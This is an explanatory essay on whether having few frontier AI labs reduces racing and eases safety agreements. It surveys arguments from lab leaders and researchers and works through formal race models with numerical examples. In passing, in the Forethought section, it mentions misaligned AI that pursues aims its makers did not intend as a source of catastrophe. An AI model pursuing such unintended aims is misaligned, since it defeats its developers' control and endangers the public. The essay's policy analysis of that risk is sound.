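# How many labs compete at the AI frontier, and whether fewer means less racing and easier agreement

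## The argument that few contenders make a safer race

Some researchers and lab founders think it is safer to have few contenders at the AI frontier, because a small number of teams will hurry less than a crowd would and will find it easier to agree on caution. The frontier is the level of capability reached by the most capable AI models at a given date. In 2026 the best known of these are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. A lab is a contender if its best model is at the frontier or within some stated number of months of it. Whether a lab that trails by half a year counts depends on the cutoff, but there are few contenders under either a generous or a strict one.

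### What it takes to build one

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training, which means running the program over enormous amounts of text and other data on specialised chips. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for AI companies, adding data and computing power ("compute") improves models so reliably that spending on research and development grows exponentially.

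When GPT-4 was the model to beat, a guest on ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, said that a lab would need a lot of money, compute, data and smart people to beat it. Adapting an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run and modify it, might cost a thousand dollars, he said, while training from scratch took some $20 million of chip time. Spending at the frontier has since grown far beyond that. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, cited leaked documents that seem to show OpenAI must raise $660 billion by 2030 before it breaks even.

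Money can buy chips and much of the data. Whether it can also buy enough people is where the case for few contenders starts.

### Why a rival makes a lab less careful

Racing means developing faster, or with less care, than a lab would choose to without rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the usual mechanism. One company cuts safety testing to release sooner, expecting to gain market share, and the others do the same to keep their place. They all end up with less testing than they wanted and roughly the same position as before.

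The table illustrates this logic with two labs that each choose to take care or to hurry. The scores are invented, and a higher score means a better outcome for that lab.

| | Lab B takes care | Lab B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A takes care | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| Lab A hurries | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B takes care, A scores 3 by taking care and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A scores 1 by taking care and 2 by hurrying. So A hurries whatever B does, and B hurries too because its payoffs are the same. Both hurrying is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no party gains by changing only its own. Yet both labs would prefer the top left cell, where both take care. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both serve longer than if both had kept silent.

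This argument depends heavily on the reward of 4 for hurrying past a careful rival. A lab that hurries may cause a disaster that ruins it along with everyone else. If that danger cuts the reward to 2.5, a lab with a careful rival does best to be careful too, and both taking care becomes a second equilibrium beside both hurrying. Which equilibrium the labs reach then depends on what each expects of the other. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, an essay in favour of fewer AI companies, concedes that the incentives may not make AI development a race at all, but adds that companies might speed up anyway if they believe they are in one.

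The release of ChatGPT fits that description. According to a *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI released ChatGPT somewhat hastily, after a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Hassabis told Mallaby that it was now "wartime".

Competition does not always make companies less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to spend considerably on safety for many types of accident, but finds that they neglect forward-looking research on rare, catastrophic ones. Buyers can stop using a chatbot that gives bad advice, but they can't compare products by the odds of an event that has never happened.

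### Three steps, often taken as one

The first claim is that elite researchers, those able to lead the training of a frontier model, are so scarce that they cap the number of contenders. An article from the think tank Brookings cites one unnamed technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number has grown. At most technology firms thousands of people could fill any given role, whereas a frontier lab that loses its staff may not survive.

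Another claim is that fewer contenders race less. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described the hope behind it, that a single team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace and deploy nothing until it was confident. An AI Impacts essay concludes that AI companies should merge or cooperate with their competitors, which economists call horizontal integration. It opposes vertical integration, in which one firm owns the whole supply chain. The essay imagines five companies that respectively make the chips, write the operating systems, collect the data, train the base models and adapt them for use. Because none has a competitor at its own level, any one of them could slow the rest if it became alarmed, whereas in a fully merged industry everything depends on the caution of one firm.

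Another reason to want few contenders, unrelated to haste, is that each project adds its own risk. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, six projects together have about a 26 percent chance of causing at least one. Independence is a strong assumption, since labs use similar methods and may well share their mistakes.

The last claim is that a small number of contenders can agree more easily on a slower pace or a common safety rule. Hassabis holds a version of it. In 2023 he refused to sign an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. *williamkiely's Shortform* reproduces his reasons from the biography. He argued that the whole world would have to pause and nobody could monitor it, and that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so almost anyone could compete afterwards. He was a little hopeful about the existing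 situation because the field had few leaders and they knew each other personally. On this view, a pause could do harm by adding contenders.

Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, quotes Hassabis counting "five or six" leaders besides his own lab, plus the Chinese labs. Even without the Chinese labs, that makes six or seven labs, and so 15 or 21 pairs that must trust each other. Hassabis nonetheless told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that the other major lab leaders agreed "at a high level" on a shared standards body, to which labs would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes a smaller step, that competing labs coordinate on safety research.

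One of these claims can be false while the others hold. Even if researchers turn out to be plentiful, the price of chips may keep the field small. Even if a small field races hard, its members may still manage to agree, and would have more reason to. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race makes it much harder for the racers to cooperate on safety research, besides taking time and money from it. If that is right, a small field that is already racing has lost part of the advantage its size was supposed to give it.

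### The hope of gathering everyone in one place

DeepMind, which Hassabis co-founded in London in 2010, came closest to acting on the whole argument. Alexander speculated that the company had hoped to gather all the AI talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could then take their time double-checking things. Mallaby's biography, as quoted in the *Book review*, supports this. Hassabis thought that a "singleton", a single project without rivals, gave the best chance of safe AI, and he imagined elite scientists working in a secluded research centre.

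The plan contributed to its own failure. In 2015 DeepMind arranged a private meeting on AI oversight and let Elon Musk host it, partly to win over a potential rival. Musk listened, then founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The reviewer is not convinced, and points out that treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons bound states more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. williamkiely thinks some competitor would have appeared in any case. The episode does show that concentration can prompt new competitors to enter, since OpenAI's founders gave the danger of AI in one company's hands as their reason for starting another.

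Mergers don't necessarily slow labs down either, and can make them faster. Google responded to ChatGPT by merging DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, a horizontal integration within one firm. The two teams had competed and disliked each other, but according to Mallaby, the merged lab overtook OpenAI in two and a half years.

### One Western project or several

The most careful analysis of the question is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It examines what would change in the extreme case, where a single project replaced the competing Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

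Merging Western labs into one project would reduce racing among them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside a single project can race each other. Regulation could restrain several projects without merging them. Separate projects may also compete on safety, by scrutinising each other's systems and publishing safety work to look responsible.

Merging Western projects into one could either intensify or ease the race with China. Forethought considers the size of the US lead the main factor, because the further ahead the United States is, the less it needs to hurry and the longer it can pause without falling behind. Pooling all Western compute might lengthen the lead, but it might also add bureaucracy, reduce innovation, invite interference such as a blockade of Taiwan, or prompt China to pool its own compute. It would also be awkward to stop a project that politicians had justified as the way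 to beat China. The effect on information security is just as uncertain, since a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more resources to defend them with, but would attract earlier and more serious attacks.

The clearest drawback the paper identifies is concentrated power, with a coup as the extreme case. A single project would have no rival with the expertise to expose malpractice and no commercial need to sell its best systems to the public, and it would be closer to the US government. The paper's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", though its firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident either way. Much depends on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, is less than 10 percent. Someone who puts that chance far higher could accept the rest of its reasoning and still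 prefer one project.

They also don't think a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs push towards fewer projects, but if revenues are more than double the cost of training, two projects can split the market and both recover their costs. Forethought compares one project with several, not three with seven. Three projects would still watch each other and race each other.

### What opponents answer

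One reply is that closeness drives haste, so two neck-and-neck rivals may race harder than many scattered ones. Forethought's point about leads applies to companies as much as to countries. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms facing a possible disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, with a risk that grows as capabilities outrun safety. When the firms are tied, both pause as long as capabilities are not too far above the safe level. Beyond that point both race, so two contenders are enough for a full race, and it happens when the danger is greatest. This reply is weaker against Alexander and AI Impacts than against people who borrow from them, because Alexander and AI Impacts asked for one cautious team with a clear lead. Three labs with almost equal models don't meet that condition, and Mallaby describes today's best models as "super close".

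Others deny that talent limits entry. Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in August 2025 that some rivals were chasing "a few shiny names" when tens or even hundreds of thousands of people could probably do the work (Fortune, 2025). He employs such people, so he gains if they seem replaceable. His number is about a thousand times the Brookings number, perhaps because his includes people who could learn to build a frontier model and the Brookings number includes only those who already know how. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how people learn through gossip, job changes, and using public information to rebuild what another lab has shown to be possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

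The remaining reply, which Alexander himself makes, is that restraint can also serve the big companies' interests. Rules that let only three big companies research AGI, slowly and carefully, would satisfy people who worry about AI and "delight the three big tech companies". He says he hates this as a sort of libertarian but would go along with it as a sort of utilitarian. Unlike AI Impacts, competition law generally treats mergers between competitors as suspect, because competition lowers prices and speeds progress. AI Impacts answers that speed is no benefit when the product may be catastrophic. Both sides can be right, since an agreement that slows a dangerous technology can also raise its price and shut out newcomers.

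### What each kind of evidence can bear

Formal models can establish what follows from stated assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that total risk rises as labs are added in its calibrated cases, even where each lab devotes a smaller share of its effort to research. In the same model, the chance of catastrophe is 75.0 percent under racing and 4.1 percent under coordination. Those figures depend on the chosen parameters, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to check them against, so the finding that racing is riskier than coordination deserves more trust than the percentages.

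Laboratory experiments can vary the number of players while holding everything else fixed, which no observer of the real industry can do. But they show how people respond to group size when the stakes are small and the rules are clear. A company with billions invested and a government watching may behave differently.

The record of market entry is the most direct test of the claim that scarce researchers limit the number of frontier labs. One new lab reaching the frontier without famous researchers is enough to refute a strict limit. Having few new labs is much weaker evidence for such a limit, since chips and money were also scarce in those years.

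Lists of signatories show who promised what, but not whether the promises changed anything. That depends on what each lab would have done otherwise, which labs seldom reveal. The 2026 attempt to slow development together involved the labs themselves and real money, but it is one recent case, and the effect of the number of labs is hard to separate from the effect of that year's alarm. Agreements on hazardous products in other industries have had decades to hold or break, and the number of producers varied from case to case. But the cost of substitutes, government pressure and the ease of inspection also varied, and any of these could explain a success that seems to come from having few producers.

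## A race model in which each team chooses how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is a well-known formal version of the claim that fewer contenders race less. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Finishing first brings an enormous advantage, but skimping on precautions can end in disaster. Extra teams usually increase the danger in the model, though in one case they reduce it.

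### The set-up

Each of n teams has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Each team's c is random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level alone.

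The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, a middling team can overtake a careful leader by doing this, but if μ is 10, it rarely can.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

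### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers at the time were in a similar position, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

All teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

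- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the expected gain is εes/μ.
- If it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. It wins with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the two cancel. Setting es/μ equal to 1/n gives s = μ/(en), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

The number of teams affects only the loss from being less careful. A team with more rivals has more scores to pass, but passing any one of them is less likely to put it first. With uniform capabilities these effects cancel, so the gain stays the same. The loss shrinks because each team is less likely to win, and a team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if it wins. With e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent, while five teams choose 1/5 and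 the risk is 80 percent.

The number of teams doesn't always matter, though. Every team takes full precautions as long as n is no greater than μ/e. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, this holds for up to twelve teams.

### When each team knows only its own capability

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A strong team can expect to win even while taking precautions, but a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too. The equilibrium safety level is x/K, where K = en − e + 1, and a team with capability K or more takes full precautions. With e = 0.5, K is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five, so a team with capability 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.8 against one rival and 0.4 against four.

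The risk of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) when μ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is about 56 percent for two teams and 72 percent for five. At μ = 6, two teams are riskier than five, with a risk of about 2.1 percent compared with 0.5 percent.

The reversal occurs because the most capable team always wins in this version, and it cuts corners only if its capability, and therefore everyone else's, is below K. Each team is still less careful with four rivals than with one, so K is 3 with five teams and 1.5 with two. At μ = 6, two teams both fall below 1.5 about 6 percent of the time (1/4 × 1/4), while five teams all fall below 3 about 3 percent of the time ((1/2)^5). When all the teams are below K, the best of five also tends to be closer to K than the best of two, so the average chance of disaster is 1/6 instead of 1/3. Multiplying these probabilities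 gives an overall risk of 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. At μ = 1, no team can reach K, so every winner cuts corners, and extra rivals make it cut more.

This exception is only weak support for a larger field. With e = 0.5, two teams and five teams are equally risky when μ is about 3.8, where the risk is about 5 percent. Two and three teams are equally risky when μ is about 2.7, where the risk is about 10 percent. Extra teams help only when skill matters so much more than haste that the risk is already fairly low. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They add that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and that the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

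### When everyone knows who is ahead

If every team knows every team's capability, only the two most capable teams affect the outcome. Call the leader's safety s and its lead over the runner-up Δ. The runner-up can stay behind and get (1 − e)s, or overtake by setting its own safety just below s − Δ and get about s − Δ. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader is any more careful than that, the runner-up does better by overtaking. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

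Suppose e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.2. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake it. If the leader chose 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for a payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 for staying behind.

The number of teams doesn't appear in this result. For example, if five teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and e is again 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2. It would still be 0.2 if the bottom three closed down. If the second team closed down or merged into the first, the lead would be at least 0.4 and the leader's safety at least 0.8. A larger field reduces safety only because it tends to narrow the gap between the top two teams. With n teams, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of μ for two teams and a sixth for five.

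So the clear leader Scott Alexander hoped for could take full precautions as long as its lead was at least e, no matter how many teams trailed it.

### Why ignorance is safer

The table gives the risk of disaster under each of the formulas.

| Enmity and μ | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| | Own capability | 67% | 83% |
| | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
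| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| | Own capability | 56% | 72% |
| | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 6 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| | Own capability | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| | Everyone's capability | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk rises from zero to 56 percent when each team learns its own capability, because a team that finds out it is weak is less careful.

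Letting teams learn their rivals' capabilities as well as their own can increase or reduce the danger, depending on the setting. When μ is large, it is rare for all the teams to be weak at once, but the top two are still quite often close, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private. When μ and enmity are both low, public knowledge can be safer. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in some situations and keep it secret in others. They admit that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

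### If the best team can lose

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score wins the whole prize, however small its margin, so a little extra safety can lose a team the prize. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a number m, the "decisiveness" of the race, sets how reliably the better score wins. At m = 6, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, and one ahead by 0.5 wins about 95 percent. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety is again its lead divided by enmity.

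A larger role for luck usually makes the race safer because cutting corners helps a team less. It also weakens the case for secrecy. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private only when m is above 6. When m is lower, the race is less decisive and public knowledge is safer, since states that find they are far apart compete less.

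They offer historical examples of both effects. In the 1950s the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up quickly. When the United States learned in 1961 that this was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so credible disclosure might have prevented the rush. But Sputnik publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and that set off a race. These examples make the mechanism plausible, but two or three chosen cases can't test it.

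Winning seems less decisive in today's AI market than in the original model, as several companies sell similar products at once. *Racing to the Precipice* would be a much better guide to a race for a system so powerful that no rival could ever catch up, and people who expect such a race have more reason to worry about close rivals.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions count, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests. Each side then benefits less from its own care, so it takes less care. If neither side knows its capability, luck plays no part, and e and μ are both 1, counting both sides' precautions equally raises the risk from 50 to 75 percent. This strengthens the case for having few projects, though their model has only two states, so it can't show how the effect grows with the number of projects.

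### If the race has many rounds, or one side minds losing more

In the original model, each team chooses its safety level once. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models development over many rounds. Teams that develop safely give up some payoff and move more slowly, while unsafe teams move faster at some risk to themselves. The repeated rounds let teams respond to each other. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) did this, reacting to their rival's earlier moves and choosing the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

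Repeating the race can also reverse the effect of information. In the repeated race of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. The effect of the number of labs holds up better. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs race over time for a divided prize, and each races harder as the number of labs grows, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given research effort does not depend on that number.

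Races can also change as they go on, so a safety level that was sensible early may not last. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that physicists at first published important results on nuclear fission openly and seemed unconcerned about an arms race. They became secretive as a bomb began to look achievable, and the race became more decisive and more dangerous.

The model also assumes that all teams have equal enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. When capabilities are public, how careful the leader is depends on whether the runner-up wants to overtake it, so the runner-up's enmity is the one that matters. A leader that dreads losing can still be careful if the runner-up wouldn't much mind coming second.

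A large lead may not be safe if the rival is hostile enough. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that is far behind is harmless because only the winner deploys. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states would deploy a risky technology before learning to make it safe. In its model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, discussing a model by Stafford and others, report that a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high.

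### If teams can enter, or agree

Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given. In their model, nobody decides that the race is too expensive or joins because the leader looks slow or untrustworthy. The model therefore can't show whether a shortage of researchers limits the number of labs, or whether a merger would prompt someone to start a new one, as DeepMind's attempt to gather the talent in one place helped prompt OpenAI. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same assumption but suggest relaxing it, pointing out that most states have never tried to build nuclear weapons. The model also leaves out what a merged team gains by pooling its staff and chips. Capturing that would require a model in which labs divide limited resources.

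Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of the equilibrium but do not model them. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) come closer to doing so in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two states each choose between pausing, which is fully safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The model has only two players because, they argue, few places have the necessary computing power and talent. Four situations are possible, depending on the gap between the states and how bad a catastrophe would be. Two match the original model, with both states pausing or both racing. In the third, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In the fourth, both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, and the pause can hold if each trusts the other to keep it.

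Roussel and colleagues attribute the two new situations partly to letting a catastrophe be worse than losing the race. But low enmity already represents that. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −3, then e is 0.25. Limiting each state to two choices probably matters more. When safety can take any value, a team can cut it slightly to get ahead, and its rival can respond by cutting a little more. A state that can only pause or race can't make such small cuts. This suggests that a clear, all-or-nothing rule would be easier to keep than a promise to be careful.

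*The IAEA Solution* also describes a pact based on exchange, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology, the leader shares other discoveries, and both keep to the deal out of self-interest. When the rewards of winning are high, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a contract that lowers enmity. Each firm promises to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes if it wins. Losing is then less bad, so the leader can be more careful. Suppose e = 0.5, firms pledge half the prize, and they value a donated dollar at 60 percent of one they keep. Effective enmity falls to about 0.31, and a team with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.64.

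Firms gain more from this contract when there are more of them, because each expects less from racing. With μ = 2 and e = 0.5, where 1 is the value of certain success, a firm expects 0.58 in a two-team race and only 0.33 in a five-team race. If all the firms pledge the whole prize, none has a reason to cut corners, and each receives the value it places on the donations. Two firms will therefore sign only if they value donations at 58 percent or more of keeping the money, whereas 33 percent is enough for five. But the contract takes effect only if every competitor signs, and Bova and colleagues do not model any added difficulty in getting five firms to sign instead of two.

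## Models of labs that divide limited resources between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* treats lost speed as the only downside of caution and does not model how a team divides its staff and chips. Real labs have limited amounts of both. A researcher who spends a week testing a model for dangerous behaviour can't spend that week making the next model stronger, and a chip can run only one job at a time. Two economics papers from 2026 model the race as a choice about how to divide these resources, and then vary the number of labs.

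In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending more on safety lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan applies the same idea to chips and adds numerical values.

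### Splitting a fixed pool

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, the firms put more of it into speed and less into safety. In their model, AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The reason is probably the same as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a firm's own carelessness matters less when the firm is less likely to win.

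Merging two labs therefore helps even though the merged lab is bigger than either was. The industry has as many people and chips as before, but devotes more of them to safety.

Above a critical number, labs keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. A simplified race with invented numbers shows how this can happen. All labs are equally likely to win, and the risk of disaster is 25 percent. The winner gets 100 if its AI is safe, and a disaster costs every lab 100, whoever caused it.

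| Labs | Expected share of the prize | Expected loss from disaster | Total for each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 25 | −6.25 |

With four labs, each would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one quits and the other three carry on with the same risk, the quitter expects to lose 25 instead of 6.25, because it still faces the disaster and can no longer win the prize, so each lab stays in. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that a firm will suffer the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well "hope to be the one that wins". In the paper's model, the risk also rises with the number of firms, so adding firms worsens their prospects faster than in the table.

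Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions on it. A rule that binds every firm would spare them a race that none of them wants. This explanation is more charitable than the suspicion that big companies want rules to shut out small ones, though the same executive could have both motives.

Even two rivals can race when racing has negative expected value. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players, with the United States and China in mind, who can do this because a catastrophe would harm both. Each undervalues waiting because it fears being second.

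### Why extra resources can help or hurt

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources also make AGI safer when it arrives, but if there are more, they make it riskier.

The simplified race suggests why more resources have different effects with two labs and with four. Winning today is worth 50 to a lab, which is a 75 percent chance of the prize minus an expected loss of 25. Carrying on in a two-lab race is worth between 0 and 12.5, and more the sooner AGI is due, because firms discount distant gains. More resources bring AGI closer, which narrows the gap between winning today and carrying on, so a lab has less reason to hurry and can put more into safety. With four labs, carrying on has a negative expected value. Bringing AGI closer makes it worse, because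 the expected loss is discounted less, so each lab has more reason to try to win.

Restricting chips can reduce the danger when many labs compete, but when few do, it may take away resources they would have put into safety. Dziuda prefers to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help even though it adds a competitor, because it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to take more care. A new lab's goals therefore matter as well as the number of labs.

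### If the pool is researchers

The fixed pool describes elite researchers, at least over a few years, better than it describes money or chips, which have both grown quickly. If about a hundred people know how to build a frontier model, as the technologist quoted by Brookings guessed, two labs could have fifty each, or five labs could have twenty each.

On this reading of the model, scarce talent alone doesn't make the race safer, because if the same hundred people spread across more labs, more of them end up working on speed. Scarcity helps only if each lab needs a minimum number of researchers, which limits how many labs the pool can staff. A hundred researchers could staff at most five labs if each needs twenty people, or ten labs if each needs ten. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues vary the number of firms to study the effects, which is a separate question from how many firms a given talent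 pool would support.

Training more researchers then gives existing labs more people, which makes AGI safer if there are few labs and riskier if there are many. It may also supply enough people to start another lab, which moves the field towards the dangerous side of the critical number.

This reading is weak in assuming that people can switch between speed and safety work as easily as money can. A specialist in training large models may be a mediocre safety researcher. If people can't switch, splitting them among more labs can't move many of them from safety to speed.

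### What a lab wants in return for a month's delay

Gan's model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's total computing power doubles every six months. The lab devotes 5 percent of it to safety research, chooses how much to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. If it uses half for capability research, the period lasts 18 months.

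Keeping a powerful model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. It builds up even if capability research stops, and a year's worth cuts all later risk to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

Delay therefore gives labs more knowledge at each level of capability but adds months of exposure to danger. Gan measures both effects in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. When labs put half their compute into research, one more month of delay removes about 0.108 through knowledge and adds about 0.026 through exposure. Allowing for rounding, the net reduction is 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month.

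A lab slows down only if the saving makes up for what it loses. Gan calls the required saving the hurdle, which equals Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs.

- r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, 0.25 percent a month. A month's delay costs a lab that much, but each lab's own research causes only one Nth of the industry's danger. For the lab's own part of the saving to cover the cost, the saving measured across the industry must be N times as large, which gives Nr.
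- κ, set at 0.075, measures how much a head start helps a lab win the market. A month's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's lead by 2.5.
- N − 1 is the number of rivals from which a lab can take the prize.
- π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. Each lab also keeps some value if it loses, and the prize is three times that value. This makes π one half with three labs.

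With three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent. Nr accounts for 0.75 percent, and the contest for the prize, which reflects the fear of losing ground, adds 7.5 percent.

A common rule that sets the same research share for every lab removes nearly all of it. If every lab slows equally, none falls behind, and the group takes the whole danger into account instead of a fraction. The hurdle drops to r, 0.25 percent a month.

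### Two, three and four labs

| | Hurdle, % a month | Compute spent on capability research | Months to the end of the stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent, the 18 months and the three companies as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. The model calculates how the risk changes from that baseline.

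Each extra lab raises the hurdle because it adds a rival to beat and reduces the fraction of the danger that each lab causes. The prize becomes a smaller share of the total as labs are added, but not fast enough to offset this. The step from three labs to four looks small only because labs hit a ceiling. Since 5 percent of compute is fixed for safety, research can't exceed 95 percent, and five labs also race at that level.

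Going from three labs to two cuts the risk by 22 percentage points. That is a large effect and favours a small field, but it still leaves a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With three labs, a common rule that can delay arrival by at most a year brings the risk to 47 percent, and making the contest half as decisive brings it to 49 percent. So in this model, a market in which customers can easily switch to a later product reduces the risk about as much as removing a competitor.

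The full common rule cuts capability research to about 1/1,700 of a lab's compute, and progress continues mainly because the stock of chips keeps doubling. Gan chose that share to maximise the labs' joint payoff, which doesn't include what the public would lose by waiting nearly six years.

### One careful lab

One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than all three slowing down together. If one cuts its research to the common-rule level, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three. For milder limits the share is only slightly higher, at 28 to 30 percent. If one lab cuts to 10 percent, its rivals drop only to 46 percent and the risk is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three cut to 10.

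A promise by all three labs to keep to the common pace would not hold by itself either, because each would gain by speeding up again. Restraint is more feasible in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can respond to each other over time.

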